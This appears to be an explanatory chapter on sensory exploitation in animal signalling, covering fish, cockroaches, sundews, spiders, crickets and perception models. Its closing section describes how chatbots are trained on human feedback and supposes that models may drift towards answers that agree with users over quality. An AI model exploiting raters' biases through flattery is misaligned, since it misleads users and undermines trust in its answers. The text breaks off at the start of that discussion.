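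Fish from species with conspicuous bands responded much less, and *Xenotoca variata* and *Chapalichthys pardalis* did not bite the banded tails at all. Across the six species, the feeding response declined as the males' bands became more elaborate, but the females' preference for banded males stayed strong. Macías Garcia and Ramirez concluded that selection had separated the two responses, so that females could stop mistaking males for food but still eat real larvae and use the band to choose a mate.

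The separation is incomplete. *X. variata* began to bite again when they saw the even more conspicuous tails of other species. This suggests that they had partly raised the threshold for their feeding response and had not simply learned to tell tails from larvae. In pilot trials, *Ameca splendens*, which has a conspicuous band, often bit at bands when a damselfly larva was also present.

The order of events is also uncertain. The decline in biting might have followed the evolution of larger bands, as the researchers suppose, or males might have been able to evolve larger bands only in species that were already less inclined to bite them. Bites do harm males. In outdoor ponds, male *A. splendens* had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres from the band area of their tails, compared with 1.6 from the corresponding area in females. When the researchers clipped males' fins, the males that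 regrew more tissue lost more weight.

This burden on males is the basis for the claim that the trap became an *honest signal*, one that reliably reflects something about the sender, such as his health. If only males in good condition can keep repairing a damaged tail, females who prefer an intact yellow band will tend to choose healthier mates. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, called this an "intriguing possibility", a way for cheats to become honest through the struggle between senders and receivers. It remains a possibility because Macías Garcia and Ramirez measured the burden the band places on males, but not whether males with better bands are healthier or father healthier young. If the burden were about the same for every male, the band would not show which males are healthier.

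Later work tested how sensory traps affect females' feeding. Saldívar Lemus (2010), in *Coevolución antagonista*, a thesis supervised by Macías Garcia, links the traps to reduced foraging efficiency. Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, argue that females evolve resistance because confusing a male's ornament with food interferes with feeding. This is a plausible reason for females to separate their responses to tails and food, since a female who keeps stopping to inspect tails catches fewer larvae.

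The sea lamprey shows another way to keep both responses. Migrating females find suitable streams by following the odour of larvae, and males attract females with one of the compounds in it. Larvae also release a second compound, which males release in relatively small amounts. Females ready to spawn avoid odour rich in the second compound, so they go to males and ignore larvae. Fissette and colleagues tested migrating females in a stream and found that they did not distinguish between the larval and male blends. Females therefore resist the larval odour only during the period when following it would lose them a mating.

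### Cockroaches and the taste of glucose

Biologists have to infer from living species how the bias changed in the goodeids, but a change in female German cockroaches' sense of taste is recent enough to study directly.

Courtship in this species depends on a meal:

1. The male touches a female with his antennae and recognises her scent.
2. He turns his back to her and raises his wings, which uncovers glands on his abdomen.
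3. She climbs onto his back and feeds on the secretion, a mixture of sugars and fats.
4. While she feeds, she is in the right position for him to reach back and grasp her genitals with his own.

McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2022), in *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches*, showed that mating depends heavily on step 3. They sealed the main gland openings of 20 males with glue, and only 10% of these males mated. All the males in two comparison groups mated, including those with glue near the openings but not over them.

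The secretion is real food, but there is very little of it, well under a millionth of a litre. To test whether it helps females, the researchers gave starving females two new males every day. The males could not mate, and their glands were either open or sealed. Females with access to the secretion lived for 15.0 days on average and the others for 13.2, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The data are compatible with both no benefit and a gain of almost four days. The larger figure would overstate the usual benefit, because females are rarely courted by two fresh males a day.

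The secretion may still carry useful information. Normally fed males mated in 73.9% of trials, compared with 48.3% for males starved for a week, and females spent longer eating the fed males' secretion. The starved males courted just as quickly, so the females were probably responding to the secretion itself. A female who simply eats where the food is better will therefore tend to mate with a well-fed male, though nobody has shown that this improves her offspring.

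Cockroach baits often mixed insecticide with glucose. Cockroaches that disliked glucose survived, and some populations evolved to taste it as bitter. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests with New Synergists*, a 2026 review, describes this as a well-defined form of resistance. The aversion has disadvantages where there is no bait. According to *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (2018), glucose-averse cockroaches learn to avoid harmless foods that contain glucose. They can also learn to avoid a smell associated with glucose after one hour and remember it for three days.

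It protected females from poison but also disrupted courtship. The male's secretion contains maltose, a sugar that an enzyme in the female's saliva quickly splits into glucose. A normal female tastes something sweet and keeps eating, but a glucose-averse female soon tastes something bitter and climbs down. *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior* (2022) reports that glucose-averse females fed in short, interrupted bouts, so males often failed to grasp them.

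Males have since changed as well. *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) compared males from a glucose-averse strain with ordinary males. The glucose-averse males produced more maltotriose, a sugar of three glucose units that saliva breaks down less readily, and they started copulation sooner, before the female had time to taste the glucose and leave. When the researchers crossed the two strains, neither change was inherited along with the aversion. The changes therefore seem to be separate adaptations, not side effects of tasting glucose as bitter. The males of these two laboratory strains could have differed for unrelated reasons, but both differences are what one would expect if selection had acted on males to get round the females' new taste.

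This is good evidence that the male's signal depends on the receiver's bias. When the bias changed for reasons unrelated to mating, the signal stopped working and then changed too. The case is a weaker example of resistance to exploitation, because the females evolved their aversion in response to poisoned bait, not to males.

### A sundew that attracts sap-sucking insects

Sundews are plants that trap insects on leaves covered with sticky hairs. Unlike a deceived cockroach, which can still climb down, an insect that lands on a sundew usually dies. The sundew *Drosera finlaysonii* has bright yellow-green leaves. In *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?*, Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this colour exploits a bias in hemipterans, the insect order that includes aphids, whiteflies and leafhoppers.

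Many sap-feeding hemipterans, such as aphids, prefer yellow to green. They find leaves mainly with a green-sensitive light receptor, whose signal is opposed by that of a blue-sensitive one, so their attraction depends on the ratio of green to blue stimulation. Yellow surfaces stimulate the green receptor strongly and the blue one weakly, which makes them more attractive to an aphid than a green leaf is. The preference probably helps the insects feed, because young and ageing leaves are often yellowish and have more nutritious sap.

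The researchers set four criteria for a predator that exploits such a bias:

1. The prey already has the bias, independently of the predator.
2. The predator has a trait that matches the bias.
3. The predator catches that prey in the wild.
4. Changing the stimulus experimentally changes the catch in the predicted direction.

They relied on earlier studies for the first criterion and tested the other three on Kinmen Island in Taiwan. They used a camera that also recorded ultraviolet light to calculate how the sundew and its neighbours would look to an aphid. To test the fourth criterion, they attached adhesive-covered strips of coloured card to plastic plants and left these among the sundews for eight hours at a time, with 14 plastic plants of each colour in total.

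| Surface | Green-to-blue ratio for an aphid | Hemipterans caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | 3.24 | most |
| Sundew leaves | 2.90 | – |
| Neighbouring grasses and sedges | 2.49 | – |
| Yellow-green card | 2.19 | second most |
| Green card | 1.47 | fewest, with no significant difference from white |

White card was the brightest of the four but caught no more hemipterans than green card, so the insects were not simply heading for the brightest object. Flies landed on all the colours about equally, which suggests that the effect depends on the hemipterans' own bias.

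The card results do not fully explain what the plants catch. Hemipterans made up 68% of the identified prey on sundews in 2024 but only 31% in 2025, when most of the prey were flies. In 2025 the yellow cards caught a larger share of hemipterans than the sundews did. The difference in ratio between the yellow and yellow-green cards is also about two and a half times the difference between the sundew and the grasses around it, so the colour of the real leaves may have a smaller effect than the experiment suggests.

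The experiment shows that a sundew-like colour attracts hemipterans, but it does not show that the colour evolved to do so. Tagawa and colleagues point out that yellowish leaves may be a by-product of growing in soil with too little nitrogen to make much chlorophyll. If so, the colour just happened to attract insects at first, and became a signal only if selection later favoured it because it brought in prey.

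### Exploiting a bias or copying a model

The sundew also raises the question of how sensory exploitation differs from mimicry. According to Tagawa and colleagues, mimicry requires a particular model that the receiver associates with some outcome, such as a meal, and the mimic must benefit from resembling that model. Sensory exploitation needs no model, because any stimulus that excites the receiver's senses in the right way will work. They think sensory exploitation evolves more easily than mimicry and may be a first step towards it.

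To distinguish mimicry from exploitation of a general bias, an experimenter could identify the plants that local hemipterans feed on, then build some artificial traps that resemble those plants and others that only share a high green-to-blue ratio. If insects came mainly to the lookalikes, the sundew would be a mimic, but if they came to any surface with a high ratio, it would be exploiting a general bias. Tagawa and colleagues have not done this experiment, so they do not rule out mimicry.

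The same question applies to the fish. A female cichlid that responds to egg-spots because they look like her eggs should prefer spots that match them in size and colour, but if she just likes small orange dots, a closer match should make no difference. The evidence so far favours the second explanation, since the spots often match the eggs poorly. The goodeid band is harder to classify. It has the length and movement of a damselfly larva, but *C. audax* attacked it before attacking a real larva, so males seem to have exaggerated whatever features trigger an attack. A copy exaggerated in this way both mimics its model and exploits a bias, and the term *sensory trap* covers both. The cockroach's secretion barely counts as imitation, since it contains real sugar.

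### Costs, resistance and their limits

Göran Arnqvist argued in 2006 that exploitation will often harm females at first, because a female who responds to a male as she would to food or danger is likely to do it too often, or with the wrong males. Selection should then favour females who resist, which favours males with stronger signals, and so on. He also noted that few studies had directly measured what exploited females gain and lose. Many studies show that a bias exists or predates the male's trait, but far fewer record the effect on a female's survival or offspring.

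Experiments can at least show both sides changing. In decorated crickets, the male attaches an edible gift to his sperm packet, and eating the gift keeps the female from eating the sperm too soon. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers bred some populations with an excess of males and others with an excess of females. Males compete more intensely when they are in excess, so they have more to gain from manipulating females. Females generally spent longer eating gifts from the populations with excess males, which suggests that those gifts had become more manipulative. How long a female ate also depended on her own population, so female behaviour had evolved too.

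Exploitation need not start with a loss to the receiver, however, as the fiddler crab's mud pillar suggests. Males of a related species, *Uca terpsichores*, build sand hoods that work in much the same way. Females find hoods more attractive when predators seem more likely, which is when shelter is most useful. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* reports that in 28 filmed visits, the chosen males were no larger than their rejected neighbours and waved no differently in height or speed. If the displays mainly guide a female to a safe burrow, following them helps her, and there is little selection for resistance.

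How strongly selection favors resistance also depends on how often receivers meet the deceiver. A sap-sucking insect that ignored yellow would avoid sundews but might miss good leaves every day. Because these insects feed on many plants and few insects ever meet a sundew, their bias for yellow is likely to persist even though responding to a sundew is fatal.

*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* models whether sexual selection, through Fisher's process, can change a preference that began as a sensory bias without any direct cost or benefit to the female. In the model, males are blue or yellow, and one colour is more conspicuous in a given habitat, to predators as well as to females. All females start with the same preference for conspicuous males. A new gene variant then appears that strengthens or weakens the preference and has no other effect on the females that carry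 it.

How fast the variant spreads depends on *D*, the measure of linkage disequilibrium between male colour and preference strength:

*D* = *x*₁*x*₄ − *x*₂*x*₃

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the frequencies of blue-type animals with the original preference and with the new variant, and *x*₃ and *x*₄ are the corresponding frequencies for yellow-type animals. *D* is zero if preference and colour are unrelated. Its size cannot exceed 0.25, and it can approach that only when both colours and both preference variants are common. If 1% of males have the rarer colour and 0.1% of animals carry the new variant, *D* cannot be larger than about 0.001. In a single population one colour usually almost replaces the other, so the variant hardly spreads. In the simulations its frequency rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations.

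Adding different habitats helped stronger preferences spread only when animals mostly stayed in their own habitat. If animals mix freely, a stronger preference becomes associated with blue in one habitat and yellow in the other, and the two associations cancel out. If two populations exchange only some migrants, the association builds up and stronger preferences can spread rapidly. A variant for a weaker preference did not spread under any conditions in the model.

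The model deliberately leaves out direct harm to females. In nature, this harm may have a much stronger effect than the indirect one the model isolates, as Kirkpatrick and Barton argued, and Arnqvist's argument relies on it. So if a preference has weakened since males began to exploit it, as may have happened in the green swordtail, the more likely cause is direct harm to the females with the strongest preference.

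## Receiver psychology: how perception, learning and memory shape signals

Some biases are responses to specific things, such as food, eggs or larvae, that a sender can imitate. Others come from how animals perceive, learn and remember in general, and a sender can benefit from them without imitating anything. These general biases may explain features that resemble nothing else in the receiver's world, such as the black outline of a swordtail's sword.

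### Easy to detect, tell apart and remember

Tim Guilford and Marian Stamp Dawkins set out the idea of receiver psychology in 1991. They argued that a good signal is easy to detect, distinguish from other signals and remember. *Receiver psychology and the evolution of multicomponent signals* (Rowe, 1999) reviews laboratory evidence on all three.

*Detectability* is how easily a receiver can pick a signal out from its background. Selection can finely adjust it, as in the wolf spider *Schizocosa ocreata*. According to *A Comparison of Image Statistics of Peacock Jumping Spider Colour Patterns* (Hardenbicker, Schubert and Tedore, 2025), the ornaments on the front of the male, which face the female, contrast strongly with the surroundings, while his colours seen from above, as a predator would see them, blend in. Many displays open with a conspicuous movement that draws attention to what follows.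 In one experiment with people, a flash of light raised the chance of hearing a very faint sound by about 30%, and it helped most when it came one to three seconds before the sound.

*Discriminability* is how easily a receiver can distinguish one signal from another. Some harmless insects copy the warning colours of poisonous ones, and predators that cannot tell them apart attack both. The poisonous species therefore gains by looking different from its mimic, which gains by keeping the resemblance. Rowe suggests that this contest could explain why warning signals often have several components. If the poisonous species adds an odour or a buzz, predators can learn to use it to tell the two species apart, which puts pressure on the mimic to copy it. Extra components also make the difference easier to learn. Rats in a maze learned which way to go in fewer trials when the options differed in both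 colour and sound than when they differed in only one.

*Memorability* is how easily a receiver learns a signal and retains it. Warning signals depend on it, since a bird that forgets which beetle made it sick will attack another. Memorability also matters when animals learn signals that they will later produce. Hand-reared male nightingales learned and repeated more of the songs they heard when a light flashed in time with the singing. Rowe points out that psychologists separate learning from memory, and that most of the evidence here concerns learning. Little is known about which stimuli animals retain longest.

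A signal's *efficacy* is how well it gets through to receivers, as distinct from the information it conveys. The nightingales' flashing light carried no information about the song but made it easier to learn. In guppies, black markings around a male's orange spots make the orange stand out, although females do not seem to choose males for the black itself. Endler and Basolo (1998) observe that models of mate choice tend to emphasise the content of signals over the efficiency of their design, even though a female must detect and perceive a male's signal before she can assess it.

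This distinction matters for sensory exploitation because a feature that only improves efficacy can spread without informing females of anything. Guilford and Dawkins, in *Receiver psychology and the design of animal signals*, cite examples in which receivers' pre-existing properties help to explain the form and origin of signals. Rowe is more cautious about which came first, and thinks that signals and perception probably shaped each other. But some animals combine senses that they do not use to communicate. Rattlesnakes combine infrared with ordinary vision, and pigeons combine vision with a magnetic sense. The ability to combine senses may therefore be older than displays that appeal to several senses.

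### Comparing sizes: Weber's law

The decoy effect in túngara frogs suggests that a female's comparison of males can depend on which others are present. Her comparisons also depend on how large the signals are. According to *Weber's law*, animals judge the difference between two stimuli in proportion to the size of the stimuli, so a difference of one centimetre is obvious between two short sticks but hard to see between two long ones.

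Caves and Kelley tested this idea, and the role of the black margin, on 24 female green swordtails. They scaled a photograph of one male to six sizes and animated the images so that each "male" swam across a tablet screen and performed a courtship manoeuvre. In each trial, a female saw two males of different sizes, one at each end of her tank, for three minutes. The researchers subtracted the time she spent near the smaller male from the time she spent near the larger one. Each female saw every pair twice, with the males' sides swapped the second time.

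Two of the six pairs show how the test works. Sizes are the male's area seen from the side, including his sword.

| Pair | Larger male | Smaller male | Absolute difference | Difference as a share of the larger male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large males | 1,054 mm² | 721 mm² | 333 mm² | 333 ÷ 1,054 = 0.32 |
| Small males | 533 mm² | 363 mm² | 170 mm² | 170 ÷ 533 = 0.32 |

The absolute difference between the large males is almost twice that between the small ones. A female who responded to absolute differences should therefore show a stronger preference when choosing between the large males. Under Weber's law, her preference should be equally strong in both pairs.

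Across all six pairs, proportional differences in size predicted the females' preferences better than absolute differences did. Caves and Kelley compared three statistical models and gave each a weight, which estimates the probability that it is the best of the set. The weights were 83% for the proportional model, 14% for the absolute model and 3% for a model in which size differences had no effect.

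They then digitally removed the black margin from the sword and repeated the experiment with the same females. Now the three models received 34%, 36% and 30%, so the size difference had almost no effect. Females spent as much time near the males as before, so they had not simply lost interest in males without a margin. Caves and Kelley concluded that the margin helps females tell males of different sizes apart. Dark edges strongly stimulate edge-detecting cells in vertebrate eyes. They also attract attention, which in people can change how large an object appears.

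The evidence for the margin is suggestive but not strong. Every female saw the males with margins first and those without about five months later, so age or experience could have changed her preferences. Comparing the two treatments directly also gives a less clear result than analysing them separately. If the margin makes sizes easier to compare, preference should rise more steeply with size difference when the margin is present. A model with this effect received a weight of 26%, while a simpler one in which the margin only raised the preference for larger males by a fixed amount received 41%.

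The proportional rule did not hold in another population. Bullough, Kuijper and Kelley (2025), in *Comparative evaluation over time during mate choice in the green swordtail*, followed the same procedure with 30 females descended from Mexican fish, whereas the earlier fish came from Belize. The females again spent more time with larger males, but neither the proportional nor the absolute difference in size predicted how strongly they preferred the larger one. The populations may differ genetically. The Mexican females had also lived apart from males since they were young, which could have made them less discriminating.

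Bullough and colleagues also showed the females males one at a time, so each female had to compare the current male with her memory of earlier ones. The preference for larger males persisted, but females spent less time with a male of any given size. They spent more time with a male if he was larger than the one before him, though the data did not show whether they judged that difference proportionally. The trials were an imperfect measure of mating preference because the other screen showed an animated female as a control, and females preferred her to the male in 69% of trials.

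Evidence from other species gives Weber's law more support as an average than as a rule. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, combined 40 estimates from 29 species, from roundworms to mammals. They described the difference an animal perceives as

perceived difference = Δ*I* / *I*ᵏ

where Δ*I* is the absolute difference between two stimuli, *I* is their average size, and *k* measures how much size affects the comparison. If *k* is 0, only the absolute difference matters. If *k* is 1, the animal follows Weber's law. In the swordtail test, the large males would then look as different from each other as the small males do. If *k* is 2, the difference between the large males would seem only half as great.

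The average *k* was 0.96, very close to the value Weber's law predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.29. But only 13 of the 40 estimates fitted the law. The effect of size was weaker than the law predicts in eight cases, stronger in ten, reversed in three and unclear in six. None of the differences between studies that Worsley and colleagues examined, such as which sense the animals used, explained the variation. Researchers therefore have to test each species, and perhaps each population, to learn how its females compare males.

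Where something like Weber's law does hold, it affects how much males can benefit from a bias towards large ornaments. Suppose females prefer longer tails. Adding 2 millimetres makes a 20-millimetre tail 10% longer, but a 40-millimetre tail must grow by 4 millimetres to stand out as much. If each extra millimetre is equally harmful to the male, selection for longer tails may weaken as tails grow. Alternatively, because females notice only large increases in long tails, tails may grow in ever larger steps.

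Caves and Kelley suggest a third outcome, in which males evolve a new component, such as a black margin, instead of a bigger version of the old one. They acknowledge that the swordtail's margin may not have begun this way, since one reconstruction suggests that the common ancestor of the genus already had it and that some species later lost it.

### Exaggerated models and shifted preferences

Weber's law limits the rewards of exaggeration, but it does not explain why receivers prefer exaggerated stimuli. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found examples of this preference in birds. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. When Tinbergen's group offered chicks models, a thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than an accurate model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, given a choice, tried to incubate a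 model egg much larger than their own.

Such an object is a *supernormal stimulus*, which triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. Gull chicks never meet red rods in the wild, so selection has not acted against pecking at them. It has only favored chicks that peck at bills more than at the other things around them. A male ornament can become a supernormal stimulus in the same way, as the banded tails of some Mexican fish seem to have done.

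Learning can produce a similar effect within an animal's lifetime. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward, it also responds to similar stimuli, but more weakly the less they resemble the original. When it learns that another stimulus brings nothing, its reluctance to respond spreads to similar stimuli in the same way. According to a classic explanation, the animal's behaviour reflects the difference between the two tendencies.

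In an invented example, a young bird learns to approach birds with 10-centimetre tails, which feed it, and to ignore birds with 8-centimetre tails, which do not:

| Tail length (cm) | Tendency to approach | Tendency to ignore | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 13 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A bird that has learned to respond to 10-centimetre tails but not to shorter ones may respond most to an 11-centimetre tail, which it has never seen. Its reluctance towards short tails reduces its response to 10 centimetres more than its response to 11. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. In 1959 Harley Hanson demonstrated it in pigeons by rewarding them for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 555. The pigeons then pecked most at about 540 nanometres, on the side away from the unrewarded light.

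A female could acquire a preference for exaggerated tails in this way if she had to distinguish long-tailed males of her own species from short-tailed males of another, even if no male with a longer tail had ever existed. But peak shift favours only moderate exaggeration. In the example, a 13-centimetre tail elicits a weaker response than the familiar 10-centimetre one.

### Simulated receivers

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak asked whether biases of this kind would appear in any system that has to recognise things. They used artificial *neural networks*, computer models in which simple units pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes the arrangement. The input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response.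 The procedure imitated natural selection:

1. The networks viewed images of males of their own species and images that they should ignore.
2. Enquist and Arak kept the networks that told them apart best, and made copies with small random changes to the connections.
3. They repeated this until the networks made few mistakes.
4. They then showed the networks patterns that none of them had met before.

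Some of the new patterns, including birds with exaggerated tails, drew stronger responses than the males the networks had evolved to recognise. This preference arose as a side effect of learning to tell males apart, even though the simulation never rewarded it, and simulated males could exploit it. If real recognition works similarly, latent preferences should be common, and an ornament could spread without revealing anything about its owner.

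Dawkins and Guilford replied in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* that networks this simple may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and so cannot establish general principles of perception. In particular, they argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals may not closely resemble peak shift or the response to supernormal stimuli. One possible difference is that the simplest kind of network adds up its inputs, so if a longer tail raises its response, a still longer one raises it further. A real animal's response usually falls once a stimulus becomes too unlike anything familiar, as the young bird's does in the table.

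Researchers' choices can also influence what a network prefers. In 1994 Enquist and Arak reported that simulated receivers had a hidden preference for symmetrical patterns, which might explain why so many signals are symmetrical. *Modelling biases and biasing models* describes a critique in which extending the simulation and relaxing its assumptions produced results that cast doubt on that preference.

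Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan took a more convincing approach because they compared networks with real animals. In 1998 they trained networks to distinguish the call of the túngara frog from noise, then played them new calls. The networks' responses predicted how strongly real females responded to the same calls. In a later study, they trained some networks to recognise a series of calls like those the frog's ancestors probably made, ending with the modern call. These networks predicted the females' responses better than networks with a different training history.

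This result partly answers the objection about simplicity, since a model can leave out most of the frog's brain and still predict its biases, though it does not show that the brain works like the network. The effect of history matters more for sensory exploitation. If two receivers can recognise the same call equally well but have different hidden preferences because of what their ancestors had to recognise, then general principles of perception are not enough to predict what a species will like.

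### Signals that are easy to process

Julien Renoult and Tamra Mendelson have proposed a more specific source of bias. Eyes and brains evolved mainly to process natural scenes, and they can save energy by representing the common features of those scenes with few active cells. According to their *processing bias hypothesis*, animals find easily processed images pleasant, so males should be more attractive if their patterns share certain statistical properties with the habitat.

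The usual measure of this resemblance is the *spectral slope*. Any image can be broken down into overlapping waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine. In natural scenes, contrast declines as the waves become finer, and on a graph with logarithmic axes the decline is close to a straight line with a slope of about −1. This means contrast roughly halves each time the waves become twice as fine. People tend to like images with this slope and often reproduce it in paintings. In an earlier experiment, Hardenbicker and Tedore found that the peacock spider *Maratus spicatus* also prefers this slope.

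Peacock spiders are tiny Australian jumping spiders whose males raise a brightly patterned abdomen during courtship. Hardenbicker and colleagues photographed males of 21 species, females of 18 of those species, and 41 patches of ground. They processed the photographs to match the green-sensitive receptor that jumping spiders probably use to judge brightness. If males exploit a processing bias, their patterns should have the same slope as the ground.

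| Images | Average spectral slope | Contrast left when the detail becomes twice as fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | −1.09 | 47% |
| Female abdomens | −1.17 | 44% |
| Male abdomens | −1.50 | 35% |

Female patterns matched the ground closely, but male patterns were clearly different, bolder and with less fine detail. Hardenbicker and colleagues concluded that processing bias plays little part in the evolution of these males' patterns. Detectability explains the result better, because a male whose abdomen had the same statistics as leaf litter would be camouflaged. That suits a female hiding from predators but not a male who needs her to turn towards him. Cuttlefish seem to use both strategies, matching the slope of their background when they hide and departing from it when they signal.

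The test has some gaps. The ground photographs came from Sweden and Queensland, while almost all of the spiders came from Western Australia, but natural slopes are similar in many habitats. Nobody has shown that females respond more to males with steeper slopes. The slope could also be a by-product of colour. Jumping spiders have few ultraviolet receptors, so a male that relies on contrast between ultraviolet and green needs large patches for the female to see the contrast.

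Processing bias may have more influence in other animals. In darters, a group of freshwater fish, species whose habitats have steeper slopes also tend to have males with steeper slopes, as the hypothesis predicts. But the males' patterns are coarser than their habitats, which may be a compromise between being easy to process and easy to see.

### Latent and permissive preferences

The preference of *M. spicatus* for natural-looking images also shows that receivers can have a preference that males of their species do little to satisfy. In Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor*, Ryan writes that most new courtship traits disappear quickly, but one that happens to match a latent preference can soon become common.

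However, a female may accept a new trait without having a latent preference for it. Yan, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Latent preference for red ornamentation drives interspecific mating*, distinguish latent preferences from *permissive* ones. A permissive female's response has a broad peak around the versions of a trait that males already show, so she also accepts versions somewhat outside that range. A female with a latent preference has a separate peak in her response at versions that no male shows.

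Yan and colleagues studied two closely related jumping spiders of the genus *Habronattus* that live in different parts of the western United States. Males of the Californian population of *H. americanus* have red on their faces and front legs, while males of the Utah population of *H. sansoni* are brown and black. The researchers put single males and females together for up to 15 minutes and recorded whether they mated.

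| Female | With red *H. americanus* male | With brown *H. sansoni* male |
|---|---|---|
| *H. americanus* | 32 of 44 mated (73%) | 9 of 38 mated (24%) |
| *H. sansoni* | 23 of 31 mated (74%) | 11 of 35 mated (31%) |

*H. sansoni* females thus mated more readily with males of the other species than with their own. If they had merely been permissive, they would have accepted the foreign males but still preferred familiar ones. The attraction also outweighed a preference for longer displays. Successful *H. sansoni* males usually vibrated and waved their legs for longer than unsuccessful ones, averaging 33 seconds, yet *H. americanus* males succeeded with displays of about 7 seconds.

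To test whether the colour was responsible, the researchers painted *H. sansoni* males with red or brown eyeliner and paired them with females of their own species. Of the red-painted males, 45% mated, compared with 11% of the brown-painted males (p = 0.027). Only two brown-painted males mated, and the difference would not have been significant if a third had. The females may also have responded to the greater contrast of the red paint, or to its novelty. Yan and colleagues think a perceptual bias for red is more likely than a preference for novelty, because red markings are common across the genus and appear even on young males that do not court.

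The widespread red markings also make it harder to say when the preference arose. Another form of *H. sansoni* has red stripes on its face, and the two species probably interbred in the past. The brown males' ancestors may therefore have been red, and the females' preference may be left over from them, as with platyfish and swords. The experiment shows a latent preference in a living population, but it doesn't show that the preference is older than red males.

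Among *H. americanus* males, 48% of those painted brown mated, compared with 54% of those painted red, and the difference was not significant. The preference for red may have weakened once red became common, as the preference for swords may have done in the green swordtail. But the red eyeliner used as paint may also have covered a natural red that females liked better, which would have reduced the success of the red-painted males.

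### When tolerance is enough

The Pacific field cricket, *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, shows how a new signal can persist without a latent preference. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song and deposits larvae that eat them alive. Over the past two decades, several new types of male have appeared, including silent ones and some whose altered wings produce a quieter rattling or purring song that helps hide them from the fly. Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals*, asked why Hawaiian females had not rejected these males.

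Welsh and colleagues played songs to wild females from Hawaii, where both the fly and the new songs occur, and from Australia and French Polynesia, where neither does. In the field, 46.6% of Hawaiian females approached the rattling song, compared with 5.4% of Australian females, but females still preferred the ordinary song to the rattle. Hawaiian females responded more to both songs, which the team calls a relaxed preference, and had not acquired a specific preference for rattling.

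The purring song drew almost no response anywhere. In a model based on recordings from the crickets' nerve cells, females could hear the ordinary song from 24.4 metres, the rattle from 0.54 metres and the purr from less than 10 centimetres. A purring male probably cannot attract females from a distance and has to rely on meeting them by chance. Hawaiian females walked around more than Australian ones when no song was playing, which would make such meetings more likely.

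The difference between the regions disappeared when Welsh and colleagues raised crickets in the laboratory, isolating females from song before they could hear. Australian and French Polynesian females approached both the rattle and the ordinary song much more often than wild females from those regions had, while Hawaiian females changed little. Females that hear few males may do best to be less choosy, and crickets outside Hawaii seem to adjust in this way. Welsh and colleagues suggest that this flexibility helped the first crickets breed after reaching Hawaii, and that the Hawaiian population later lost it and became permanently responsive.

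The order of events is uncertain here too. Hawaiian females have lived with the fly and with silent males for many generations, so their preferences may have relaxed partly in response to silent males rather than before they appeared. The low Australian figure also reflects a general reluctance to approach songs in the field, since few wild Australian females approached even the ordinary song. The researchers created a supernormal song to confirm that these females could respond.

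Relaxed preference is a rival explanation to sensory exploitation, and it gives females a much smaller role in the origin of the signal. Under sensory exploitation, a new trait spreads because females respond to it more than to the old one. In the crickets, females respond less to the new trait, but they accept it often enough for another advantage, such as protection from the fly, to outweigh the difference. Suppose a rattling male attracts three-quarters as many females each night as an ordinary male but lives twice as long. Over his life he attracts one and a half times as many. If females almost never approached a rattle, his longer life would gain him very little.

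If females later evolve a preference for the new song, the population will look much as it would after sensory exploitation. Biologists can distinguish the two explanations by giving females whose ancestors never encountered the new trait a choice between it and the old one. Females with a latent preference should choose the new trait, as *H. sansoni* chose red, whereas permissive females need only accept it sometimes.

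## AI systems trained on human responses

Female animals shape male signals without meaning to, because the males they choose leave more offspring. Companies that build AI chatbots deliberately use people's choices, recording which of a model's answers people prefer and adjusting the model to produce more like them. If people also lean slightly towards something other than quality, such as agreement with their own views, the adjustment can push the answers in that direction too. Judging whether this is exploitation in the biologist's sense requires knowing how the training works and how it has affected the answers and the people who read them.

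### From human text to high scores

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. They *pre-train* the network on a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, until it predicts well what comes next.
2. They *fine-tune* it on sample questions with good answers, written by people or by other AI models, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
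3. They have it write two or more answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. From many thousands of these choices they train a second network, the *preference model*, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
4. They have the language model write more answers, score them with the preference model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

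Steps 3 and 4 make up *training on human feedback*. The usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a program towards whatever earns it a reward, which here is the score. Developers use a preference model because step 4 needs far more ratings than people could supply. Some developers skip it and adjust the language model directly on the rated pairs, and some replace part of the human rating with an AI judge. A simpler method, *best-of-N sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

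### How a slight preference grows

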